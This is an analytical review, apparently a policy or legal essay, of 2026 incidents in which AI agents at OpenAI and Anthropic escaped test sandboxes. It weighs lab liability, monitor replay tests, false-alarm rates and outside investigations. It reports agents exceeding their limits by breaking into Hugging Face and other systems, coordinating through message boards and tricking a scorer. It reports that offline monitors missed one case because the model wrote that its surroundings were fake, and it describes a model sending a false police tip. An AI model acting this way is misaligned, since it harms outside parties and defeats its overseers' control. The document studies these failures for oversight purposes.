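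A lab can also be judged against its own published framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, both of which tie stronger protections to more dangerous abilities. A lab that breaks a promise in such a document is in an awkward position, because it had itself declared the precaution reasonable and affordable. American courts usually admit a company's internal rules as evidence of what care required but do not treat them as the legal standard, partly because doing so would penalise companies for setting themselves strict rules.

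These frameworks also have a gap where the July incidents occurred. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" ability, but requires them during development only for models at the top level, "Critical". A lab could keep every such promise while testing a dangerous research model in a weak sandbox. Compliance would therefore show little about the lab's care, and it would be easier for a lab that promised less. Comparing a lab's safeguards with its practices in the rest of its business is a stricter test, and both OpenAI and Anthropic fall short of it by their own accounts.

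The closest thing to a shared written standard was the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), published on 3 June, five weeks before the July breakout. The Forum is an industry body whose members include both companies. The paper recommends familiar measures for organisations that run agents, including sandboxes, limits on outgoing network traffic, monitoring for unusual behaviour and, where appropriate, logs that investigators can use later. It also recommends *least privilege*, which means giving each user or program only the access its task needs.

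The brief also warns that agents may inherit weaknesses from their tools that the developer does not know about. It says a tool's risk depends on what data it can reach, what it can change and whether it can communicate beyond the agent's boundaries. OpenAI's package service stored files that agents could write and had its own internet connection, so by these criteria it was a high-risk tool even before anyone found a flaw in it.

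The brief has clear limits as a legal yardstick. The Forum calls it a preliminary overview, and it deals mainly with attackers who manipulate agents in ordinary use. It does not discuss hacking tests run with safeguards removed, though it notes that the same protections may also prevent accidental harm from agents that exceed their instructions. It came too late to show what Anthropic should have done in January or April, and five weeks is a short time to rebuild a research network. It is most useful as evidence that industry specialists considered these measures well established by June. If the specialists were right to recommend them for an agent that manages someone's email, the case for using them around an agent ordered to attack is stronger.

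### The charge that the labs skipped the basics

Many security practitioners think no new standard was necessary. CSO Online, a trade publication for security managers, interviewed half a dozen of them in October. *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026), a post on an apparently automated blog, reports that they attributed the breakouts to neglected security basics rather than to misaligned models. In an August Axios article, *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, Aviv Nahum of Above Security called the incidents "preventable security mistakes". Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, told Axios that when safety depends entirely on the test environment, the environment becomes the weak point.

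The principles behind this criticism are old. In Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, a security researcher notes that the profession has long applied least privilege, network separation and layered defences to human users and ordinary software. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security company Forescout similarly writes that security teams have dealt for decades with firewalls that block one route while an overlooked connection leaves another open.

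These commentators mostly work for companies that sell such protections, and they knew the outcome when they spoke. Their charge is more convincing where one can identify the principle and how OpenAI departed from it, as with its logins. By design, OpenAI had given many research workloads the same login for the package service. Agents used that login to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw, and on 26 June they used it as the starting point for taking administrator control. Separate logins with narrow permissions would have followed the ordinary rule of least privilege. They might not have stopped agents capable of finding unknown flaws, but they would have made it harder for the agents to contact each other and easier for staff to see which run was doing what.

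In OpenAI's favour, it had tested and validated the sandbox, and parts of it worked. On 9 July an agent that had taken full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's outbound controls refused the connection. The agent got out only by exploiting the package service. A breach through previously unknown flaws isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness, since organisations with excellent security are also breached this way. But layered defence exists because such flaws turn up, and the package service gave agents a way round the outbound controls.

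Axios also reports the reply that safeguards were off for the sake of measurement. This does not answer the critics, because it explains why the filters were off, while their complaint is about the test environment.

Anthropic can't attribute its incidents to a previously unknown flaw. An Infosecurity Magazine article treats the two companies' cases as different classes of failure, because the other company's model found a new route while an operational mistake at Anthropic left one open. Checking that a supposedly closed network is closed is among the most basic security measures. Anthropic's best defense is that it had hired a specialist to build the environment and that both sides misunderstood the arrangement. Hiring a specialist is often reasonable, but leaving the work unchecked is less reasonable when one test takes almost no effort and the model inside has been instructed to attack.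 Anthropic itself lists checking every route to the internet and watching the logs in real time among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

Robert Costello of Merlin Group told Axios that he would expect the leading AI companies to set the standard for "designing systems that assume human error". The legal standard is more modest, requiring a developer to take the care that a reasonable developer with the same knowledge and skills would take. These companies knew more than almost anyone about what their models could do.

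### Payment without proof of carelessness

Judging care in this way is slow and expensive, and some lawyers would rather avoid it. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, proposes putting advanced AI in the same legal category as blasting with dynamite and handling nuclear waste. These activities remain dangerous even when everyone is careful, so the law applies *strict liability*, meaning that whoever carries out the activity pays for the harm it causes, whatever precautions they took.

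Porcaro argues that AI companies' own statements support this, since the companies say that their models are quickly getting better at breaking into systems and that no safeguard is perfect. Under the proposal, the company that hosts a model and the one that uses it might both be liable for the full harm from testing or using it, so the victim could collect from either. Judges and juries would not have to work through current research to decide what careful design looks like, and AI companies would have a financial reason to invent better protections.

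Existing law offers only limited support. When courts decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, they consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that frontier AI could conceivably qualify, particularly if systems become able to carry out cyberattacks on their own, but that courts are quite hesitant to add to the list of such activities. One of their examples was a computer worm that escapes from a lab's test environment. They presented it as a case of careless development, for which ordinary negligence law would be enough.

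OpenAI's best defence against a charge of negligence is that no reasonable precaution would have held agents able to find unknown flaws. But the more persuasive that defence is, the more OpenAI's tests resemble blasting, an abnormally dangerous activity that ordinary care cannot make safe. Critics who say that basic security would have prevented the incidents will find it harder to argue that the tests were abnormally dangerous, because they are saying that ordinary care would have made them safe.

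Porcaro concedes that the doctrine developed around physical injury and property damage, while the July incidents involved stolen data and cleanup costs. Negligence claims face a similar obstacle because, as Choi explains, courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss, though data breaches have become a notable exception. Porcaro suggests that state legislatures could remove the obstacle by statute. They would then have to define which models count as advanced, whether the rule covers a sealed test as well as a released product, and how a lab and a supplier such as Irregular should divide the costs.

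Under strict liability, a victim would still have to show who caused the harm. Hugging Face knew an agent had attacked it but didn't know whose it was, and neither of the organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. Strict liability doesn't help people who never learn they have a claim. It also doesn't work well for the largest disasters because, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, a company can't pay more than it has.

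The effect of strict liability on safety is also uncertain. It pushes a company to use whatever it knows about preventing harm, but Choi notes that if developers do not know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost, the rule only penalises them. The labs plainly knew how to do this for the shared login and the open connection, but they may not have known how to do it for hundreds of agents cooperating through folder names.

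A strict liability rule would also leave open whether the lab had been careful before the incident, because a court could award damages without examining its precautions. The court would have little reason to ask why nobody was reading the agents' reasoning in July, so Hugging Face might recover its costs without anyone learning the answer.

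## Whether the new safeguards would have stopped these incidents and would stop different ones

To try to show that their safeguards now work, both labs have run them on records of the incidents. This is called a *replay test*, and it checks whether a safeguard would have caught what happened. Replay tests require few resources and use real rather than staged misconduct. A safeguard that fails one clearly needs more work, but a pass is harder to interpret.

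### OpenAI's results

OpenAI's most important claim is that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught "the initial relevant activity" and paged security staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't say when this alert would have come, but its timeline sets some limits. Agents reached the public internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and first got a Hugging Face server to return internal data at 04:38 on 11 July. An alert "more than a day" before that could have come as late as the early hours of 10 July. By then, agents had already run code in a Modal customer's application and stored files in someone else's account at the service OpenAI has not named. The alert might therefore have come in time to protect Hugging Face but too late to protect the others.

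OpenAI also replayed some of the records through auto-review, a feature of its coding product Codex in which a second model checks risky actions before the agent carries them out. In one passage of its report, the company writes that auto-review would have flagged "a multitude" of the dangerous actions. In another, it calls the experiments preliminary and writes that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. It doesn't say how many records it tested or how it chose them.

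OpenAI measured the hundredfold fall in attacks on outside infrastructure in an evaluation it built after the incident, not in a replay. The evaluation compared models with and without the instructions and software of a finished product. One passage names ChatGPT as that product, while another names Codex and puts the rate below 1 per cent of the baseline. The passages may describe two measurements or the same one under different product names, and neither gives the baseline.

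The baseline matters because labs run these tests many times. Suppose agents attack outside systems in 10 per cent of runs without the product's instructions and in 0.1 per cent with them. In 1,000 independent runs with the instructions, the chance of at least one attack would still be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. One attack can be enough, because agents can share what they find, as they did in July.

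OpenAI reports that its product filters would have flagged the models' output in ExploitGym as unsafe. This is almost certainly true, because the test consists of attacks.

### Anthropic's results

In its September assessment, Anthropic reported how each safeguard performed on each of the three incidents it had disclosed in July. It had discovered the January incident too late to study it in the same depth.

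| Safeguard | Mythos 5 (malicious package) | Opus 4.7 (company with the same name) | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product classifiers for cyber misuse | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Auto mode, which checks each action before it runs | Would have blocked 66% of actions | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, which reads records afterwards | Would probably have missed it (flagged about 1% of actions) | Would have caught it (about 50%) | Would have caught it, because the model wrote about the harm |
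| New real-time monitor | Catches it; no figures | Catches it; no figures | Catches it; no figures |

The product classifiers' perfect score means little because the opening instructions, which describe a hacking exercise, triggered them. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40 per cent of turns in each record, including many from before the model had reached the internet. Anthropic leaves the classifiers off in such tests because they flag the assigned attack as well as the unauthorised one.

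Auto mode has the opposite weakness. It would have let through 93 per cent of the research model's actions, perhaps because Anthropic instructs it to allow normal capture-the-flag activity. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent keeps running and can try something else. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 usually left the real company alone after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. After three blocks in a row, auto mode prompts the user to decide whether to proceed. The runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so this would have helped only if someone had been there to answer.

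The offline monitor failed because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages and actions, it flagged about half of them. In the research model's case, the monitor caught the incident only because the model's reasoning described the harm, and it flagged nothing when shown the actions alone. Labs therefore have good reason to monitor both with and without the reasoning. Anthropic says it is making the offline monitor more robust and has meanwhile added another monitor aimed at incidents like these.

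Even a perfect offline monitor checks the record only after the event. It could have shortened the seven months that the January incident went unnoticed, but it could not have prevented the attack.

### What a replay leaves out

A safeguard's designers usually know the incident they are testing it on. They may have adjusted the safeguard until it caught that incident, so its success may not show that it would catch different ones. Anthropic's results give a rough idea of how much this matters. The real-time monitor, which the company built after the incidents to detect sandbox escapes, caught all three. Auto mode, which it built for a different purpose, would have dealt with two.

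Three incidents are too few to estimate a monitor's success rate, because a rather poor monitor could catch all three by chance. One that catches only 37 per cent of such incidents would do so about one time in twenty, since 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is roughly 0.05.

OpenAI's main result also concerns its current monitoring, which it revised after the incident. The result is some evidence about whether the company's protections are adequate today, but little about whether OpenAI should have extended its older monitors to these tests before July. To find out, someone would have to run the June version on the July records. Leaving that version off was a serious omission if it would have produced an alert, but extending it would have made no difference if it would have missed everything. OpenAI's technical report describes no such test, although the company is well placed to run one.

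A replay also uses the record of a run that nobody interrupted. If a safeguard had blocked the fortieth action, the rest of the record would no longer show what the agent would have done. It might have stopped or tried something worse. Anthropic tried to address this with reruns, but says it did too few to know how often Mythos 5 would have got past a block.

### The cost of false alarms

Neither lab published a false-alarm rate with its replay results. Without one, a detection rate is almost meaningless, because a monitor that flagged every run would catch every incident.

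False alarms matter most when the danger is rare. Suppose a lab carries out 100,000 test runs, of which 10 are dangerous. (Anthropic's July review found a similar rate, about four harmful runs per 100,000.) The monitor flags 90 per cent of the dangerous runs, a measure called *recall*, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It produces 9 true alerts (0.9 × 10) and about 1,000 false ones (0.01 × 99,990), so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real.

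| Share of harmless runs flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Perfect recall would add only one true alert to each row. Reducing false alarms would help the people who answer alerts far more.

Checking alerts in stages can reduce the number of false ones. OpenAI's new monitor does this by passing suspicious activity to automated investigators. If the investigators in this example dismissed 98 per cent of the false alerts and kept 95 per cent of the true ones, staff would receive about 20 false alerts and eight or nine true ones. Anthropic's wider search of its records also worked in stages, and the first pass flagged about 2 per cent of the transcripts. But later stages can't recover a dangerous run that the first stage missed.

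False alarms also determine whether OpenAI can keep to its new rule on pausing work. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is an improvement on 27 June, when on-call staff let a suspicious run continue.

In the first row of the table, if the 100,000 runs took place over a month and every alert led to a page, staff would face about 33 false alerts a day. Spending half an hour on each would take nearly 17 hours a day for every team involved. If they could clear 80 per cent in time, the rule would still require them to pause about 200 harmless runs that month. OpenAI can reduce the load by paging staff only for severe alerts, but then its monitor has to classify severity correctly.

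People who see a hundred false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss the real ones too. Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training tasks, and the company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing such warnings.

### From an alert to a stop

How quickly a lab acts on a true alert also matters. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's own stores, took full control of a machine and created an administrator account.

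OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. With the 30 minutes allowed for investigation, the target is about an hour. That would have been fast enough on 19 July, when the agents reached the store of secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert. It would have been too slow for part of the Hugging Face breach. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first extracting data from its server. Staff who learned of the attack only when it began could have limited it but not kept those credentials safe. The monitor therefore has to detect the escape from the sandbox, which came three days earlier.

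OpenAI is also working on a system that would end evaluations automatically if staff did not answer a page quickly. In Anthropic's internal cyber tests, the real-time classifier ends the task without waiting for a person.

### Protections that act on the model's conduct

Besides monitoring, the labs have changed their instructions and training. Anthropic's reruns of edited incident records provide evidence about both changes.

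One experiment is relevant to the new requirement that prompts set out the limits of an exercise. Researchers added a reminder to the Mythos 5 record that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns since. The original run contained 1,881 actions, so a limit stated once at the start could lose much of its effect. But the experiment doesn't directly test the new requirement, because the model had already begun its attack when it saw the reminder, and a limit stated at the start might keep a model from beginning one.

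Opus 4.7 responded more strongly to the operator's note. It went on to interact with the real company's site in about 69 per cent of reruns of its unedited record, but in none of the reruns with a firm note from the operator prohibiting access.

Giving a model a way to quit may be the most promising precaution. The research model had begun looking for other targets after its assigned machine shut down on schedule. When researchers changed its instructions so that it could end a broken task without penalty, it quit in every rerun within four turns of finding the machine gone. The January incident could also have ended with the model quitting. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times, then broke into someone else's systems.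 The rules that Anthropic gave its partners on 31 August require them to check that a task has a solution but do not mention checking that the model can quit. That check would take little effort and could prevent kinds of incidents that nobody has thought of yet.

Anthropic's newer models behave better in simulations, but not reliably well. In a recreated hacking test with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, against 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In ordinary programming and data tasks that the model could not finish without crossing a sandbox boundary, the rates of attempted escape were 59 per cent for Mythos 5, 15 per cent for Opus 5 and 0 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

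The newer models took severely harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were fake, and in these simulations they were right. They might be more careful in a real system, or they might wrongly decide that a real system is fake, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results outside the laboratory.

Anthropic also recreated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its production models carried it out, but a model deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks attacked in 38 per cent of runs. This supports the labs' decision to remove flawed training tasks, a measure that could help against many kinds of incident.

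### A better test

A fairer test of a monitor would use incidents its designers had never seen. Someone outside the design team would collect them from other companies and other kinds of work, and add staged ones where real ones were scarce. The lab would freeze the monitor before the test, and any later change would require a new test.

The testers would then mix these incidents with many ordinary records. Many of the ordinary records should come from hacking tests in which the model attacked only its assigned target, because these are the hardest to tell apart from real incidents. The lab would publish how many incidents were missed and how many false alarms there were for each kind of work.

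The number of incidents limits what the test can prove. By the same calculation as before, catching ten out of ten would rule out a true recall below about 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a recall below 95 per cent would take 59 incidents without a miss. There are still too few real agent incidents for that, so labs would have to share records or rely heavily on staged cases. The calculation also assumes that the next incident will resemble those in the test, which nobody can guarantee.

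The people who answer alerts need testing too. A lab could stage an alert without warning the on-call team, sometimes at night, and measure how long the run takes to stop. Some drills should be ambiguous, like the port sweep of 27 June, because staff are unlikely to hesitate over an obvious emergency.

OpenAI is adding decoys and automated probes to check that its detectors respond, and Anthropic asks partners to run supervised escape attempts. These measures test containment and detection, but neither lab has published results from staff drills.

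### Closing a gap and correcting the process

A lab can fix the specific fault that led to an incident without changing the habits that produced it. NASA's two space shuttle disasters are an example. In 1986 *Challenger* broke apart after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. NASA redesigned the joint, and the new one held on later flights. In 2003 *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had never fully corrected the organisational causes of the *Challenger* accident. Before both accidents, managers had grown used to a known defect because earlier flights had survived it, and schedule pressure had weakened the response to engineers' concerns.

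The right remedy for an incident depends on its cause, and Anthropic's explanation of the cause has changed. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the open connection. If that were the only cause, checking the connection would be enough. But Anthropic now also blames the models' recklessness and biased reasoning, and one experiment in its September assessment supports the claim of bias. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

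The July diagnosis went wrong because Anthropic's investigators believed what the model had written about its surroundings. The offline monitor made the same mistake in the replay. Retraining the monitor would fix one problem, but the company also needs investigators who test what a model says about itself before they rely on it. Anthropic says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

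The September assessment also traces part of the problem to a decision about training. Anthropic had made two versions of Mythos 5, one of them using early forms of exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries, for example by accepting failure when a task is impossible. The version without these exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake made on imperfect information, and has since found that a wider set of them reduces biased reasoning.

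Dropping the exercises was more defensible at the time than it looks now. Anthropic had some evidence that they made the model lazy and little evidence that they worked. Restoring them closes the gap, and the company says it won't accept "this sort of compromise" with more powerful models. To correct the process, it would also need rules on how large a drop in safety scores blocks a release and who decides when the evidence is weak.

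OpenAI's new escalation rules are closer to a process fix. In August the company was drafting a list of conduct that staff must report, including attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. The list would have covered the message board that staff saw in late May and again on 27 June, so reporting it would not have depended on how important one team thought it was. The rules will also specify which teams must take part in a response and who may pause the work.

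These rules apply only after someone or something has detected a problem. They don't cover the earlier decision about which work to monitor, and they don't stop executives from putting a release date ahead of a warning. That reportedly happened when two employees emailed about monitoring before the breach. OpenAI says it is also reviewing the practices that shaped its response, but it has published less about that review than about its technical fixes.

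Outsiders could check whether OpenAI applies the 30-minute rule honestly by asking whether staff have ever stopped valuable work because of an alert that turned out to be false. If they never have, either the monitor is extraordinarily accurate or staff are finding reasons to keep working despite alerts.

### Anthropic's October report

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes further cases from a wider review of its records. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got round limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had minimal effect on the real world.

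Most of them did not come from hacking tests. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes how Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool, then used a flaw on the server to finish its calculation. In September, Anthropic had written that the misconduct in the July incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything. The university case is far milder, but it shows a similar tendency to work around an obstacle instead of stopping. Keeping hacking tests offline does not address that tendency in other settings.

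The most widely reported case was a false tip to the police. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, suggesting it might have information on a case. The site marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it.

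The model had not clearly broken its instructions. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that they prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out sending forms. A list of forbidden actions will always leave something out. In its August rules for cyber tests, Anthropic asks evaluators to state the permitted actions as well, which would be a better approach for this kind of test.

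According to the police department's dates in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip, so faster reporting would have shortened it by nine days at most.

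The case also shows the limits of Anthropic's earlier searches. Its July review covered only hacking tests. The much larger search described on 9 September found no case "of similar or worse severity" beyond the four break-ins. That statement can be true even though a model had sent a false tip to the police. The search may not have covered the record of the tip, or the tip may have counted as less severe. Readers could easily have taken the statement to mean that nothing else had happened.

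The model sent the tip before the August fixes existed, so the tip doesn't show that they failed. Its discovery in late September doesn't show that the new monitoring had missed it for weeks either, because a monitor that checks new work may never read old records. Anthropic found the case because it had widened its review, which counts in its favour. Evidence against the fixes would have to come from a similar event in September or later, in work that the new monitoring was supposed to cover.

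According to the October report, Anthropic told the police that it ended the automated testing process after finding the tip, which suggests that the process was still running after the August changes. Anthropic then extended its cutoff of live internet access to all internal evaluations. Its protections have thus expanded in steps. The spring security drive left out evaluations, the August measures concentrated on hacking tests and high-risk training, and the October measures covered other kinds of evaluations. Each step closed a gap, but a lab that had corrected the underlying process would look for the next gap before an incident revealed it.

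OpenAI's coverage rule could leave a similar gap. It requires monitoring for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the police tip came from one of Anthropic's smaller models. A weak model is less likely to break out of a sandbox, but sending a form takes little ability.

Later evidence on OpenAI's measures is more limited. The Los Angeles Times mentions that the company disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September. A count like that can't show whether the safeguards work, because better monitoring also finds more cases.

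In another replay, Anthropic tested its automatic detection and blocking tools on the October cases, and they blocked every one, according to the Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic is still keeping live internet access off until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, so it evidently doesn't consider that result enough.

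## What outside investigators could check, and what they would need

The timelines, replay results and lists of fixes come almost entirely from the companies whose care is in question. The most thorough outside look at any of the July incidents so far is METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI invited them to carry out.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had first planned for two days at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in their data. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free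 use of OpenAI's models, which it values at about $400,000, to analyse the records.

The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as much less reliable than human researchers. For much of the analysis they used GPT-5.6 Sol, other copies of which had taken part in the attack. They could not question the research prototype that took most of the actions, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it even for OpenAI's own researchers.

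OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test encouraged the misconduct. The period included the port-sweep alert of 27 June and the outage of early July, but none of the questions covered how OpenAI's staff had interpreted either. The investigation also excluded the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned fixes. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. Their findings therefore cannot establish whether OpenAI took reasonable care before July or whether its protections are adequate now.

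The investigators corrected a common account of the agents' motive. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the media often described the breach as an attempt to cheat on the test. The investigators told Forlini that the agents could already generate the answers by then, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automatic scorer. A lab that accepted the media's account might have concentrated on hiding its answer keys, which would not have addressed this motive.

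OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR says that, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 of these quotes to protect its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

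A list of redactions cannot show what investigators chose to soften themselves. METR admits its team knew the report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. It also defends the arrangement because OpenAI let outsiders in during its own inquiry, answered their questions openly and supplied more data when they asked.

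Critics called the team too small and the scope too narrow, and asked why nobody from outside had examined the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. Some argued that a report is not independent if the company under investigation can redact it and decide whether the investigators return. The complaint about scope is justified if the aim is to judge the company, but less so if it is to understand the agents. Redaction did limited damage because METR could tell readers about it. METR's dependence on being invited back is harder to correct for, since readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

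According to Forlini, OpenAI's own 37-page report omits the prompt that researchers gave the agents, any code, and the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. Hugging Face's slightly shorter account includes lines of code and evidence from its systems. Of the missing items, the prompt would be the most useful for judging earlier care, because it would show whether OpenAI had set written limits on what the agents could attack. METR and Redwood's seven questions included the agents' instructions, so outsiders could at least look into the subject.

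### Anthropic's review and the newer terms

On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it planned to work with METR on an independent review of its own incidents. Preparations for the review revealed the January break-in. No findings from the review appear to be public yet.

METR has since published two other assessments of Anthropic that readers could mistake for it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report of August. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), published in November, examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR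 was free to say so. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this 11-week study is separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents.

Anthropic has meanwhile offered better terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes an arrangement announced in October that gives six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may challenge these publicly without revealing what they cover.

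Customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information remain off limits. The exclusion of privileged information could matter a great deal in an inquiry into earlier care, because companies often investigate accidents through their lawyers, and the most candid account of who knew what may then be privileged.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas banks do not choose their examiners. NDTV reports that experts see this kind of choice as a threat to evaluators' independence.

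OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to assess, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use and whether monitoring would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. These questions mostly concern whether today's protections are adequate.

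Apollo's terms would make it harder to investigate earlier care. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. But OpenAI has never explained why on-call staff advised that the run of 27 June could continue, and if nobody wrote the reasons down, investigators could learn them only by talking to those staff.

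### The records that would answer the questions

According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. METR also offers, in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, to analyse whether a developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm. These proposals concentrate on models, so to judge a developer's care, investigators would also need records of what its staff decided.

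| Question | Record that would answer it | What the labs have published |
|---|---|---|
| Which protections did the lab already use, and where? | Dated inventory of safeguards by type of work | General descriptions from both; no dated inventory known |
| Had the lab considered this danger, and who allowed the test to run without a safeguard? | Risk assessments and exemptions signed before the test | Explanations from both after the event; no earlier assessment of these tests known |
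| What did staff notice, and why did they carry on? | Log of alerts, with each decision and its reasons | OpenAI: a timeline with some alerts and decisions, but few reasons. Anthropic: no log known |
| Would a missing protection have been worth its cost? | Proposals that managers rejected or postponed, with cost estimates | OpenAI: the computing cost of its new monitoring. No rejected proposals known from either |
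| Would the old monitor have caught the incident, and will the new one catch the next? | Every version of each monitor, with its rates of missed incidents and false alarms | Anthropic: detection rates for some monitors on three incidents. OpenAI: general replay results. No false-alarm rates known from either |
| Are the announced fixes in place and working? | Confirmation by someone outside the lab | Progress reports from both; no independent confirmation of the full list known |

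"None known" is a weaker claim than "unpublished", because information missing from one source may be published in another. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, describes the monitoring of the company's internal coding agents in more detail than its blog posts do.

The inventory would probably be the easiest record to produce, and investigators could learn a lot from it. If it showed that in June OpenAI monitored the reasoning of agents in every kind of risky work except hacking tests, the company would have to explain the exception. If it showed that half of all risky work went unmonitored, the fault would lie in the general policy. OpenAI's published statement that monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding agents is consistent with either possibility.

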